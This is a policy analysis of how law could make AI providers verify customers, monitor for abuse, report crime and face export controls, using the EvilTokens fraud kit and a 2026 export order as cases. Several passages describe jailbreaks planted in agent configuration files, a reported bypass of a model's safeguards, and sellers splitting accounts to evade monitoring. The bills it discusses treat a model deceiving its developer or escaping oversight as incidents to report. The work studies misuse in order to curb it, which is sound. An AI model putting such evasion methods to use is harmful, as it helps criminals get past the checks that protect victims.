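OpenAI and Anthropic tie their strictest checks to dangerous capabilities. If the law did the same, most of the objections would be weaker, because far fewer people would have to hand over a passport, and those who did would mostly be professionals who get something in return.

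A law limited to dangerous capabilities would cover some serious cases. The attacker who used Claude Code against Mexican government agencies asked for the kind of help that these programmes now restrict. But the law would have missed EvilTokens, because summarising mail, translating it and drafting a polite request for payment are ordinary uses of AI.

A duty to verify every customer would cover the operators of EvilTokens if they had opened their own accounts, but it would also subject every student and hobbyist with an API key to the same check. In the invented negligence example, checking everybody cost four times as much as checking only the bulk users and stopped just two more kit sellers.

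A graded duty is probably the best option. Every API customer would supply basic identifying details, and the provider would verify the identity of customers who wanted restricted capabilities, planned to process other people's text in bulk, or let outsiders direct the model freely. The 2024 draft similarly set a minimum and let each company adapt its checks to the risk.

Kit sellers would try to stay below the threshold. A seller could spread stolen mail over fifty small accounts, just as money launderers split large deposits into small ones to avoid reports to the authorities. To catch this, a provider would have to notice that the accounts shared a payment card, an internet address or standing instructions, and it could learn most of that only by watching the accounts after they opened.

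## Duties to monitor use and report abuse

Calls for AI providers to "monitor" their customers after sign-up often combine several duties. A duty to look requires a provider to search its traffic for abuse. A duty to act requires it to respond to abuse it knows about, for example by closing an account or cancelling a stolen key. A duty to tell requires it to pass on what it knows, perhaps to the police, a regulator, another provider or the victim.

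A legislature can impose a duty to monitor use, to report abuse or to act on it without imposing the others. American online services must report child sexual abuse images to a national clearing house once they know of them, but the statute does not require them to search for such images. EU law on hosting mostly imposes a duty to act, because a host that ignores a clear warning loses its exemption from liability. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires AI hosts to search their customers' traffic for fraud, so providers that do this are enforcing their own terms of service.

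### What a provider can see

A host can see the text of each request and its answer. It can also see when the request arrived, the internet address it came from, and the card that pays the bill, and these details can link one seller's separate accounts. But the address normally belongs to the seller's server, so the roughly 1,000 criminals who used EvilTokens would have looked like one customer.

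Some of this evidence disappears quickly. OpenAI normally keeps API text for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but it approves some customers for "zero data retention", under which it stores none. According to its documentation, Groq by default stores no text from ordinary requests, except in temporary logs for fixing errors or investigating suspected abuse, and any customer can switch those logs off. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want such terms. A host that stores no text can still run an automated filter on it as it passes through and keep the result, but it cannot search earlier text. When Sekoia described EvilTokens' use of AI in March 2026, a host with 30 days of stored text could have searched it for matching requests, while a host with none could only have checked new requests from that day on.

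Resellers mix many people's requests together. OpenAI lets developers attach a scrambled identifier for each of their users so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the whole business, but this works only if the reseller assigns the identifiers honestly. In February 2026 Anthropic described a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed ordinary customers' requests with those of a company harvesting Claude's answers to train its own model. Someone reviewing one of those accounts might have seen only unrelated everyday questions.

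A host also never sees how its model's output is used. Cisco Talos found that the ARToken panel can send email from the victim's account and create inbox rules that hide the evidence. The host would know that its model had drafted a payment request, but not whether anyone sent it or whether the mailbox's owner had consented.

### The pattern in EvilTokens' requests

Translating and summarising business emails are ordinary tasks. Accounts-payable software extracts account numbers and payment deadlines every day, as the kit's models did.

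An alert for unusual spending would not have caught the kit either. At roughly 13 cents a mailbox, reading all 12,000 inboxes linked to the service would have cost about $1,500, or $7 a day over seven months.

A reviewer who could see many calls together would have had more evidence of abuse, because the kit sent the same instructions for each victim and requested a fraud score each time. The repetition alone is weak evidence, since a bookkeeping firm might also use one set of instructions to read many companies' mail. The scores are stronger evidence because few honest businesses rank their clients by how easy each one would be to defraud, although a company that trains staff with simulated phishing might.

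A careful seller could ask for a "priority score" instead, or run each step on a different account. EvilTokens partly did this by splitting its work between OpenAI and Groq. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) also describes AI-assisted lures, the emails that started the attacks. Whichever provider's model helped with those emails had a better chance of spotting the crime, because a fake invoice notice can look suspicious by itself.

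Check Point Research reports that criminals have put jailbreaks, instructions that get round a model's safeguards, into the configuration files that agent programs load. Some of these files go to the model with each session, so the provider could search for the recurring text. Criminals could avoid an exact match by rewording the file, so the provider would also have to look at what the agent does.

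### Why most alarms are false

Because few of a provider's customers are criminals, even a good detector is unreliable. In an example with invented numbers, a host has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of them criminal. Its detector flags 95 per cent of the criminal accounts and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the honest ones, so it flags 95 criminal accounts and about 5,000 honest ones.

The detector catches 95 criminals. It also flags 0.5 per cent of 999,900 honest accounts, or about 5,000. The chance that a flagged account is criminal is therefore 95 in 5,095, or 1.9 per cent. In general, if p is the share of accounts that are criminal, D the share of criminals the detector catches and F the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags, the chance is

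pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

Because p is tiny, the chance that a flagged account is criminal depends far more on the false-flag rate F than on the detection rate D. Even a detector that caught every criminal would raise that chance to only 2.0 per cent. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one honest account in 10,500, roughly a fiftieth of the rate in this example.

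If the host closed every flagged account, it would remove 53 honest customers for each criminal. Having an employee review each account for 20 minutes would take about 1,700 hours, roughly one person's working year. A large provider could afford that, but the review would work only if 20 minutes is enough to recognise a pipeline like EvilTokens and the host still has the text.

Looking only at risky accounts helps, but less than it seems to. Suppose 5,000 accounts process other people's text in bulk and 20 of them are criminal.

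| Accounts searched (invented numbers) | Criminals caught | Honest accounts flagged | Chance that a flagged account is criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000, with 0.5% of honest accounts flagged | 95 of 100 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 5,000 bulk users, with 0.5% flagged | 19 of 20 | 25 | 43% |
| 5,000 bulk users, with 5% flagged | 19 of 20 | 249 | 7% |

The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it, because honest bulk users' work resembles the criminals' work and will trigger more false alarms.

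Once a researcher has taken a kit apart and reported what it contains, the host can search for that kit's particular instructions, which hardly anyone else sends. A duty to act on detailed warnings would therefore cost less than a duty to look for abuse unprompted, and would hurt fewer honest customers, but it would do nothing about kits that no outsider has examined.

### What providers' own reports reveal

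Several providers publish accounts of the abuse they have stopped. In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. Anthropic's published figures cover bans of every kind. It closed about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 of its decisions, or about 3 per cent of those appealed. The low reversal rate could mean that Anthropic makes few mistakes or that its appeals process rarely corrects them.

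The Google case most relevant to criminal kits is Xanthorox, which its seller advertised as a purpose-built AI for hacking. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox actually ran on several commercial AI products, including Google's own Gemini models, and that it had closed the accounts it could link to the service. Security researchers had written about Xanthorox ten months earlier, in April 2025.

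Nobody can work out a typical time to detection from such cases, but some lasted long enough to do serious damage. Anthropic's August 2025 report described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against about thirty targets. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and closed accounts as it found them, but the group had already broken into a few of the targets. Microsoft discovered the stolen keys in the Storm-2139 case in July 2024 and sued that December.

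Banned users often return. OpenAI's June 2025 report described a Russian-speaking malware author who signed up with temporary email addresses and used each account for one conversation about one small code improvement before abandoning it. Closing an abandoned account does not stop the author, and no single conversation reveals the whole project. Anthropic found that the proxy networks selling access to Claude replaced each banned account with a new one. In April 2025 Microsoft reported blocking about 1.6 million automated sign-up attempts an hour across its services, which gives some idea of how easily criminals can try again.

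A banned user can also continue the work elsewhere. In a February 2026 report, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help.

Companies choose which of the cases they catch to publish, so their reports cannot show what share of criminals they miss. A regulator could estimate that share by hiring testers to open accounts and run a harmless imitation of a kit on fake mailboxes, then recording how many of the accounts the provider found and how quickly. In September 2026, four senators, two from each party, introduced a transparency bill that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose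 more*). A disclosure law could usefully cover the results of tests like these, because more case studies would not show how many criminals providers miss.

### Rules in Europe and China

Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars authorities from imposing a general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor the information they handle or actively look for illegal activity, but it allows narrower orders. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), under an earlier version of the rule, the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to order Facebook to remove posts identical or equivalent to one they had found unlawful. On the same reasoning, a court could perhaps order a host to block a known kit's instructions. The host would need to scan every customer's requests to find them, but it would not have to judge whether unfamiliar requests were criminal.

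The EU Digital Services Act's ban on general monitoring orders protects only intermediaries, and it is doubtful whether an AI host is one. A host outside the act has neither its liability exemption nor its protection against monitoring orders. A member state could then try to impose a duty to monitor, subject to data-protection law and the right to privacy. If the act does cover the host, Article 7 lets it search voluntarily without losing its exemption merely for searching.

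Article 18 of the same act requires a hosting service to inform the police when it learns something that makes it suspect a crime threatening somebody's life or safety. The duty does not cover invoice fraud, but it might cover an attack in which an agent shuts down a hospital's computers.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These are incidents that lead directly or indirectly to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that sets reporting deadlines depending on the harm, and Meta has refused to sign it. The definition does not exclude harm caused by a criminal customer, so the duty could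 cover an attack on a power grid by somebody using a hosted model.

The duty would still not have covered EvilTokens. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The larger of the two Llama models took about 6 × 10²⁴, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token, and the smaller took far less. Groq did not develop either model, so the duty would not have applied to Groq. It is also uncertain whether money lost to fraud counts as harm to property.

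China's rules are closer to what victims of a kit would want. Article 14 of its 2023 measures on generative AI services requires a provider that discovers a user engaged in illegal activity to warn or restrict the user or end the service, keep records, and report to the authorities. The measures cover services to the public in mainland China, including those sold through an API. Because these duties apply to any crime, however small, a government that treats much political speech as illegal can also use them against dissidents. This is a strong reason for other countries to list the crimes that such a duty covers.

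### Bills in Congress

The most prominent American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with Trahan and four other members. It would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report "critical safety incidents" to a new official in the Commerce Department. An incident qualifies if somebody steals or tampers with the model's weights, the developer loses control of the model, the model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, or a catastrophic risk causes actual harm. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomes its 72-hour reporting deadline because an earlier proposal had allowed 15 days.

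A customer's crime would normally count only as a catastrophic risk that had come true, meaning a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model must also have acted in one of the ways the bill lists. One is theft without meaningful human oversight, including theft by false pretences, so an agent in a kit that defrauded companies by itself would meet that requirement. But at $130,000 a victim, it would need to commit about 7,700 frauds to pass $1 billion, and they would all have to count as one incident.

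The bill would also let members of the public submit confidential reports. A researcher who had taken apart a dangerous kit could report it to an official, but the official would only be required to review reports from developers.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding their own obligations on AI developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But it would preserve generally applicable laws and rules on how businesses use AI. A state that wanted to require hosts to report fraud could argue that its law was not about catastrophic risk, and this would be easier to argue for hosts that don't develop frontier models.

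The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced as H.R. 9477 on 25 June 2026, has a wider range of triggers. It would let the commerce secretary decide which models and developers to cover. Those developers would have to report attempts by a model to escape oversight, thefts of weights, capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons, and some near misses. These triggers mostly concern what a model can do. But a developer might learn of a capability through a customer's crime, as could have happened with the break-ins at Mexican government agencies, and its report would then have to name any suspected attacker.

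Companies have a reason not to look for abuse, because evidence of it can give them the knowledge that makes them liable. Moran's bill also addresses this problem by barring anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it. The developer could still be liable if a victim proved the same facts independently. A law on customer crime would benefit from a similar protection, as long as the protection did not excuse a host that filed a report and kept serving the account.

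Moran is also a co-sponsor of Ted Lieu's bill to require a "kill switch" in the most powerful models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for refusing. The government would be unlikely to shut down a model that millions of people use just to stop one criminal kit.

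| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Does it cover invoice fraud by a customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Hosting services | Promptly | No |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Doubtful, and not for small models |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Providers serving the public in China | No fixed number of days | Yes |
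| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours, or 24 hours to the police if life is at risk | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Developers that the commerce secretary designates | 7 days | No, unless the secretary adds it |

LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as referred to two House committees on 23 July. The bill will expire if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

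### Reporting customers to the police

An American bank must file a suspicious-activity report with the Treasury when it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime. It normally has 30 days to file, must not tell the customer, and is legally protected from being sued over the report. One advantage of a similar duty for AI hosts is that, in a case like EvilTokens, a single agency could receive reports about the translations from one company and about the fraud drafts from another, and connect the two.

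Canada has debated whether AI companies should have a duty to report threats of violence. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the public learned that OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account months earlier. The Logic reported that OpenAI had chosen not to report the conversations, and that the government was considering a duty to report suspected imminent violence. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), law professor Emily Laidlaw said that such a law was possible but that reporting every suspicion was "just not workable". In June, the government introduced Bill C-34, which would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. In rdnewsNOW's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of the group Artificial Intelligence Governance and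 Safety Canada, said the bill's effect would depend on the details.

*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues against a duty to report. The police in Tumbler Ridge knew about the killer's mental-health crises and the guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the text of a chat. It argues that companies afraid of penalties would report anything ambiguous, and the police would have to investigate it. In the invented example above, a host that reported every flag would send the police about 5,000 reports on innocent people in order to identify 95 criminals.

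*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), published by a University of Minnesota law journal, argues that a law can require reports of clear threats and leave the hard cases to an independent panel of experts. The panel would take those decisions away from companies worried about their reputations, but it would need funding, and it would have to review far more cases of fraud than threats of violence.

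The lack of context matters less for fraud than for violence. Someone who types a violent fantasy into a chatbot may never hurt anyone, but a kit's request to draft a forged payment demand is already a step in the crime. A host that has matched an account to a known kit has much better evidence than OpenAI had about the killer. A sensible duty would therefore start once a person has reviewed and confirmed the match, not when a detector first flags the account.

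American privacy law may restrict what AI hosts can report. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what some online services may voluntarily give the government from their customers' communications. It makes exceptions for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, and for evidence of a crime that the service obtained inadvertently. The second exception does not cover fraud that a company finds with a scanner built to look for it. It is unclear whether the act covers AI hosts, so a new reporting law should settle what they may hand over.

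There is also a broader privacy objection to reporting duties. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, argues that governments cannot respond to Tumbler Ridge simply by making companies monitor private conversations and report them. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and they may stop if they think the police could read the answers. Kit traffic comes mostly through APIs, so a legislature could leave consumer chatbots out of a fraud-reporting duty and still cover most kit traffic. But API traffic also contains private information, including the stolen mail of victims that the kits process.

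Warning those victims may be more urgent than reporting to the police. A host that finds stolen mail in a request can often see whose it is and which payment the criminals are after, and a phone call that day could stop the transfer. Kapko reports that Microsoft and its partners identified and notified potential victims in the EvilTokens takedown. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Moran's bill would require a host to notify victims.

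### Sharing lists of banned customers

A kit seller who loses an account at one provider can open another elsewhere the same day. A shared list of banned customers would make that harder, and banks in some countries have one. British banks and lenders record suspected fraudsters in a database run by the non-profit Cifas, whose rules require evidence strong enough to take to the police. AI companies share less. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats, but Groq and most of the smaller hosts that a kit seller could use are not members.

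Names work poorly on a shared list if kit sellers sign up under other people's. When a seller uses a stolen key, the account belongs to a victim, and a careless provider could list that victim, or someone whose passport a thief had copied. A mistaken ban by one company is a nuisance, but a mistaken entry on a list that every provider uses could shut a small software business out of the tools it depends on. In the base-rate example, a host that listed every flagged account would list 5,000 honest customers.

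European law would restrict a shared list of customers to refuse. Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to process data about criminal offences only under official control or where a law authorises it with safeguards. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision about a person when it calculates a score on which lenders rely heavily. People have a right not to be subject to such decisions, with some exceptions. A provider that automatically refused everybody on the list would be open to the same argument. In the United States, competitors who agree to refuse the same customers risk a claim under antitrust law, and people on the list could sue for defamation.

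A fair list would need human review before each entry, notice to the person listed, an appeal to someone outside the company that made the entry, and an expiry date. Notifying the person conflicts with the secrecy of bank-style reports, because a kit seller who learns of an investigation may destroy evidence. The police could ask for a short delay in the notice, after which the provider would have to explain the ban. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to give reasons when they close an account for illegal content or a breach of their terms.

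Providers could share descriptions of kits instead of account holders' names. If Groq had recognised EvilTokens, it could have sent OpenAI the structure of the kit's requests and the internet addresses of its servers, with no personal details of the account holder. OpenAI could then have looked for an account that translated mail for the same servers. Each company that received the description would also find it harder to claim ignorance later. Matching the stolen emails themselves across the two companies would be the most accurate method, but both would then have to keep some trace of every customer's text, even for customers who had paid to have none of it stored.

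## Export controls on access to AI models

Customer checks and abuse monitoring leave each provider to decide whom it serves. Export controls give part of that decision to a government, which can require a company to get permission before a technology reaches particular people or countries. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to a hosted AI model for the first time, after warnings that people could use the model for hacking. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

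### Whether a request to a model is an export

American controls on technology with both civilian and military uses rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Many of the terms in those rules date from a time when exporters mostly shipped physical goods.

The rules apply to items, meaning goods, software and technology. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use something else, such as the drawings for a jet engine. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, with technical thresholds above which an exporter may need permission. A model's weights can be listed because they are a computer file. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last week of the Biden administration, added an entry for the unpublished weights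 of certain advanced models. The Trump administration never enforced it, and Morrison Foerster reports that the chip rule of November 2026 deleted the entry.

An export happens when someone sends or takes an item out of the country, physically or over the internet. If OpenAI emailed the weights of GPT-4o-mini to a buyer in Spain, that would be an export. Using the model to answer the buyer's questions is harder to classify, because the weights stay on OpenAI's computers and only the answers are sent abroad. An answer could contain controlled technology, such as instructions for making a controlled item, but a translated invoice would not.

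The rules also apply when nothing is shipped. A company releases technology when it explains the technology to a foreign person, or lets that person inspect an item in a way that reveals it. A release inside the United States counts as a deemed export to the person's home country. An American firm that shows controlled source code to a Brazilian engineer in Boston needs a licence if it would need one to send the code to Brazil. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the home country is the one where the person most recently took citizenship or permanent residence. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign.

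Deemed exports matter for an AI developer's foreign engineers, who may have access to the model's weights. API customers see neither weights nor code. The nearest thing to a release through an API is harvesting, which means collecting enough of a model's answers to train a copy. A proxy network that Anthropic described in February 2026 was helping a company do this.

An export licence is government permission for a transaction, and it names the item, the recipient and usually the purpose. Officials can review a sale of machine tools this way, but a company that hosts an AI model handles far too many requests to license each one. A licence would have to cover a customer instead, and it would depend on the customer's stated plans.

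The end user is the person abroad who finally receives and uses the item, not a shipping agent who passes it on. By that reasoning, the operators of EvilTokens were something like shipping agents, since about 1,000 buyers were using the models through their service. A host that asked the operators to name the end users would have had to rely on people who were selling to criminals to answer truthfully.

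### What BIS had told cloud companies

BIS had considered remote computing before, in three advisory opinions that the cloud industry has relied on for years. In 2009 it concluded that when a customer uses rented computing power to produce controlled data and then sends the data abroad, the customer is the exporter. In 2011 it concluded that a cloud company therefore needs no deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data. In 2014 it found that letting customers use software through the internet is not an export as long as they don't download it.

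The 2014 opinion addresses an arrangement almost identical to a hosted model. Kit sellers who send mail to GPT-4o-mini use software in the cloud without downloading it, so under that opinion OpenAI does not export anything to them.

The 2009 opinion fits AI models less well. Its reasoning suits a company that supplies only computing power while the customer does the design work. When a customer abroad asks a model for code that breaks into a particular server, the model writes that code on the host's computers. If the code or the accompanying explanation is controlled technology, the government could argue that the host exported it. Latham & Watkins cautions that the opinions are specific to their facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud.

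Under a 2016 amendment, people who store controlled technology in the cloud do not export it if they encrypt it end to end and meet some other conditions. An export happens only when they give someone abroad, or a foreign person in the country, the means to decrypt it, such as a password. An API key resembles a password but gives much less access, because its holder can query the model but cannot read the weights.

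### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. Mythos 5 went to a smaller group. Both are the same underlying model, but Anthropic had lifted some of the safeguards in Mythos, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

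Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports that an American company told senior officials researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards. The method reportedly gave anyone who used it access to the model's full hacking ability, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that the government had not given it detailed written evidence.

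On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic. From then on the company needed a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

Anthropic switched both models off for everybody that day, including Americans, but kept its other models available. The company said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, and The Next Web (2026) adds that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows a user's probable location, not their nationality, and shared company keys made it even harder to tell foreign users from Americans. Greenberg Traurig warned companies to look for every internal tool, sales platform and autonomous agent that could send a request to the models for a foreign colleague.

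Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not mention Fable 5, the version of the model with more safeguards, so that version remained unavailable. The same day, another AI developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models to a small group first.

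The department withdrew the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

As a measure against crime, the letter was both too broad and too narrow. It took the models away from hospitals and security teams as well as criminals. Yet its terms covered only foreign persons, while the worry was a jailbreak, which anyone can use. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality and obey the letter exactly, an American criminal in Chicago would have kept access to Fable 5 and a security researcher from Canada would have lost it.

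### Two legal grounds and one abandoned lawsuit

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly, mostly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, about named customers in China. The department can send them quickly because it doesn't have to publish a rule first.

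The letter cited section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown points out that BIS had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. To count as technology, the model would also have to be necessary for developing, producing or using something else, which the letter did not identify. The government could have pointed to hacking software, since some technology for developing it is already on the control list. Anthropic could have answered that people wrote such software long before Fable 5, so the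 model was not necessary for it.

The model's reported capabilities gave some factual support to the military-intelligence ground. But the rule behind that ground concerns particular countries, while the letter covered all foreigners.

It was also unclear whether the letter applied to remote access at all. Mayer Brown reads it as treating API access as a controlled release, contrary to the three opinions, which were still on the BIS website. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is less sure. Its *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* quotes the letter's definition of transmission, which covers sending or taking the model out of the country "in any manner", and points out that a user of a hosted model never receives the weights. Anthropic evidently assumed that API access counted. Wilful violations of export law carry criminal penalties, so few companies would have risked relying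 on the other reading.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, arguing among other things that the department had gone beyond the 2018 act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Legion dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of the firm's lawyers, who thinks every company building on American AI still faces the same danger of sudden disruption.

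She has a point, because the withdrawal did not settle the law. The department could send the same letter to another provider, which would have the same two unanswered objections and the same reasons to comply before contesting it.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a clearer power since before the Fable episode, with Chinese companies in mind. American law stops them from buying the most advanced AI chips but has mostly not stopped them from renting time on such chips in other countries. Representative Bill Huizenga argued during the House debate that the ban on buying these chips should extend to renting them.

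The *Remote Access Security Act*, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS can license. Remote access means that a foreign person uses an item under US jurisdiction over a network, from somewhere other than where the item is. The definition applies only if the commerce secretary has determined that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It includes access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", though the bill would not make it easier to convict anyone of a crime.

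Before the bill could ban anything, BIS would have to brief two congressional committees and then write regulations choosing the items, countries and licence terms.

An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 and stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025 as H.R. 2683. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. Senators from both parties had introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025. It went to the Senate Banking Committee. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported on 30 July that it still awaited a vote, gave it a meaningful chance of passing, and suggested that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will expire if it is still pending when this Congress ends.

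The two versions differ in ways that matter a great deal to AI hosts.

| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access BIS could license | Any foreign person's | People and organisations from China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Which items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the control list |
| Which services | Any network connection | Rented infrastructure only |
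| Would it cover a hosted model? | Probably | No |

IAPS wants the Senate to add managed platforms, including services that let a customer train, adjust or operate an AI model. The addition is meant for Chinese companies that train models on someone else's platform. But "operate" is broad, and a government lawyer could argue that EvilTokens' sellers operated a Llama model when they sent Groq their instructions and a batch of mail.

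Supporters think only a general power will last, because nobody can predict what foreign governments will want to rent next. Representative Michael Baumgartner gave the House examples well beyond chips, including tools designed for offensive cyber operations. IAPS warns that a bill covering every online service would give the executive branch sweeping authority over ordinary software, a warning that carries more weight after June. IAPS nonetheless argues that Congress could include hosted models and use the bill to set limits on model controls, so that officials stop relying on ill-suited powers.

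The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has meanwhile restricted some remote access without the bill, through a rule of November 2026 on chip exports. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips abroad if it knows that the data centre will use them to sell large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China or other embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre that later starts serving such companies on that scale also needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. BIS says it aims to keep these companies from using American chips to train and run advanced models.

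Neither version of the bill would have done much about EvilTokens. The Senate version would not apply to people in Britain. The House version could, but only if the secretary found that a service that translates invoices posed a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Llama models are also published, so they fall outside export jurisdiction, though the chips they run on may fall within it.

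### The older control on hacking tools

Governments have been trying to control the export of hacking software for more than a decade, and their experience is probably the best guide to how a control on hacking by AI would work. The effort began after researchers found in the early 2010s that European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it on dissidents. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their export control list. The arrangement is a group of about forty countries that agree on common lists and enforce them under their own laws.

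Intrusion software must avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and it must also either extract or change data, or alter how a program runs so that it will accept outside instructions. The control applies to systems and programs specially designed or modified to generate, deliver or command such software, and to technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself. The drafters wanted to control the tools sellers use without treating everyone with an infected laptop as an exporter.

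Security professionals objected strongly when BIS proposed in May 2015 to put the Wassenaar control on intrusion software into American law. The draft would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. People who find and repair software flaws work across borders, and they exchange code that attacks a flaw to prove it exists. A company with a Dutch engineer in its Texas office might have needed a deemed-export licence before the engineer's colleagues could discuss a bug with them. BIS received hundreds of comments, shelved the draft and went back to the other Wassenaar members. In 2017 they agreed that the control on technology would not apply to disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to cyber incidents.

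BIS published a new version of the rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. It kept the broad licence requirement but added an exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets exporters supply most customers in most countries without applying for a licence. The exception is unavailable for places under the strictest embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea, and mostly unavailable for government agencies in countries the US considers a security concern. Private customers in China or Russia can receive items only in certain cases, for example if they are banks or hospitals, or if the exchange is part of disclosing a flaw or handling an incident. A separate allowance covers deemed exports to private individuals from those countries.

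An exporter also loses the exception, even for customers in friendly countries, if it knows or has reason to know that somebody will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without the owner's authorisation.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department repeated the mistake of 2015. Its letter to Anthropic made no exception for defenders or for the company's foreign engineers, some of whom might have been the right people to fix the jailbreak. The department added both exceptions within two weeks, but only for Mythos 5.

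### Testing the precedent on criminal kits

EvilTokens would probably fall outside the intrusion-software control, because its victims approved the sign-in themselves and the kit did not need to defeat the protections on any device. A kit whose agent wrote, planted and then controlled exploit code would fit much better, because the definition covers generating, delivering and commanding intrusion software.

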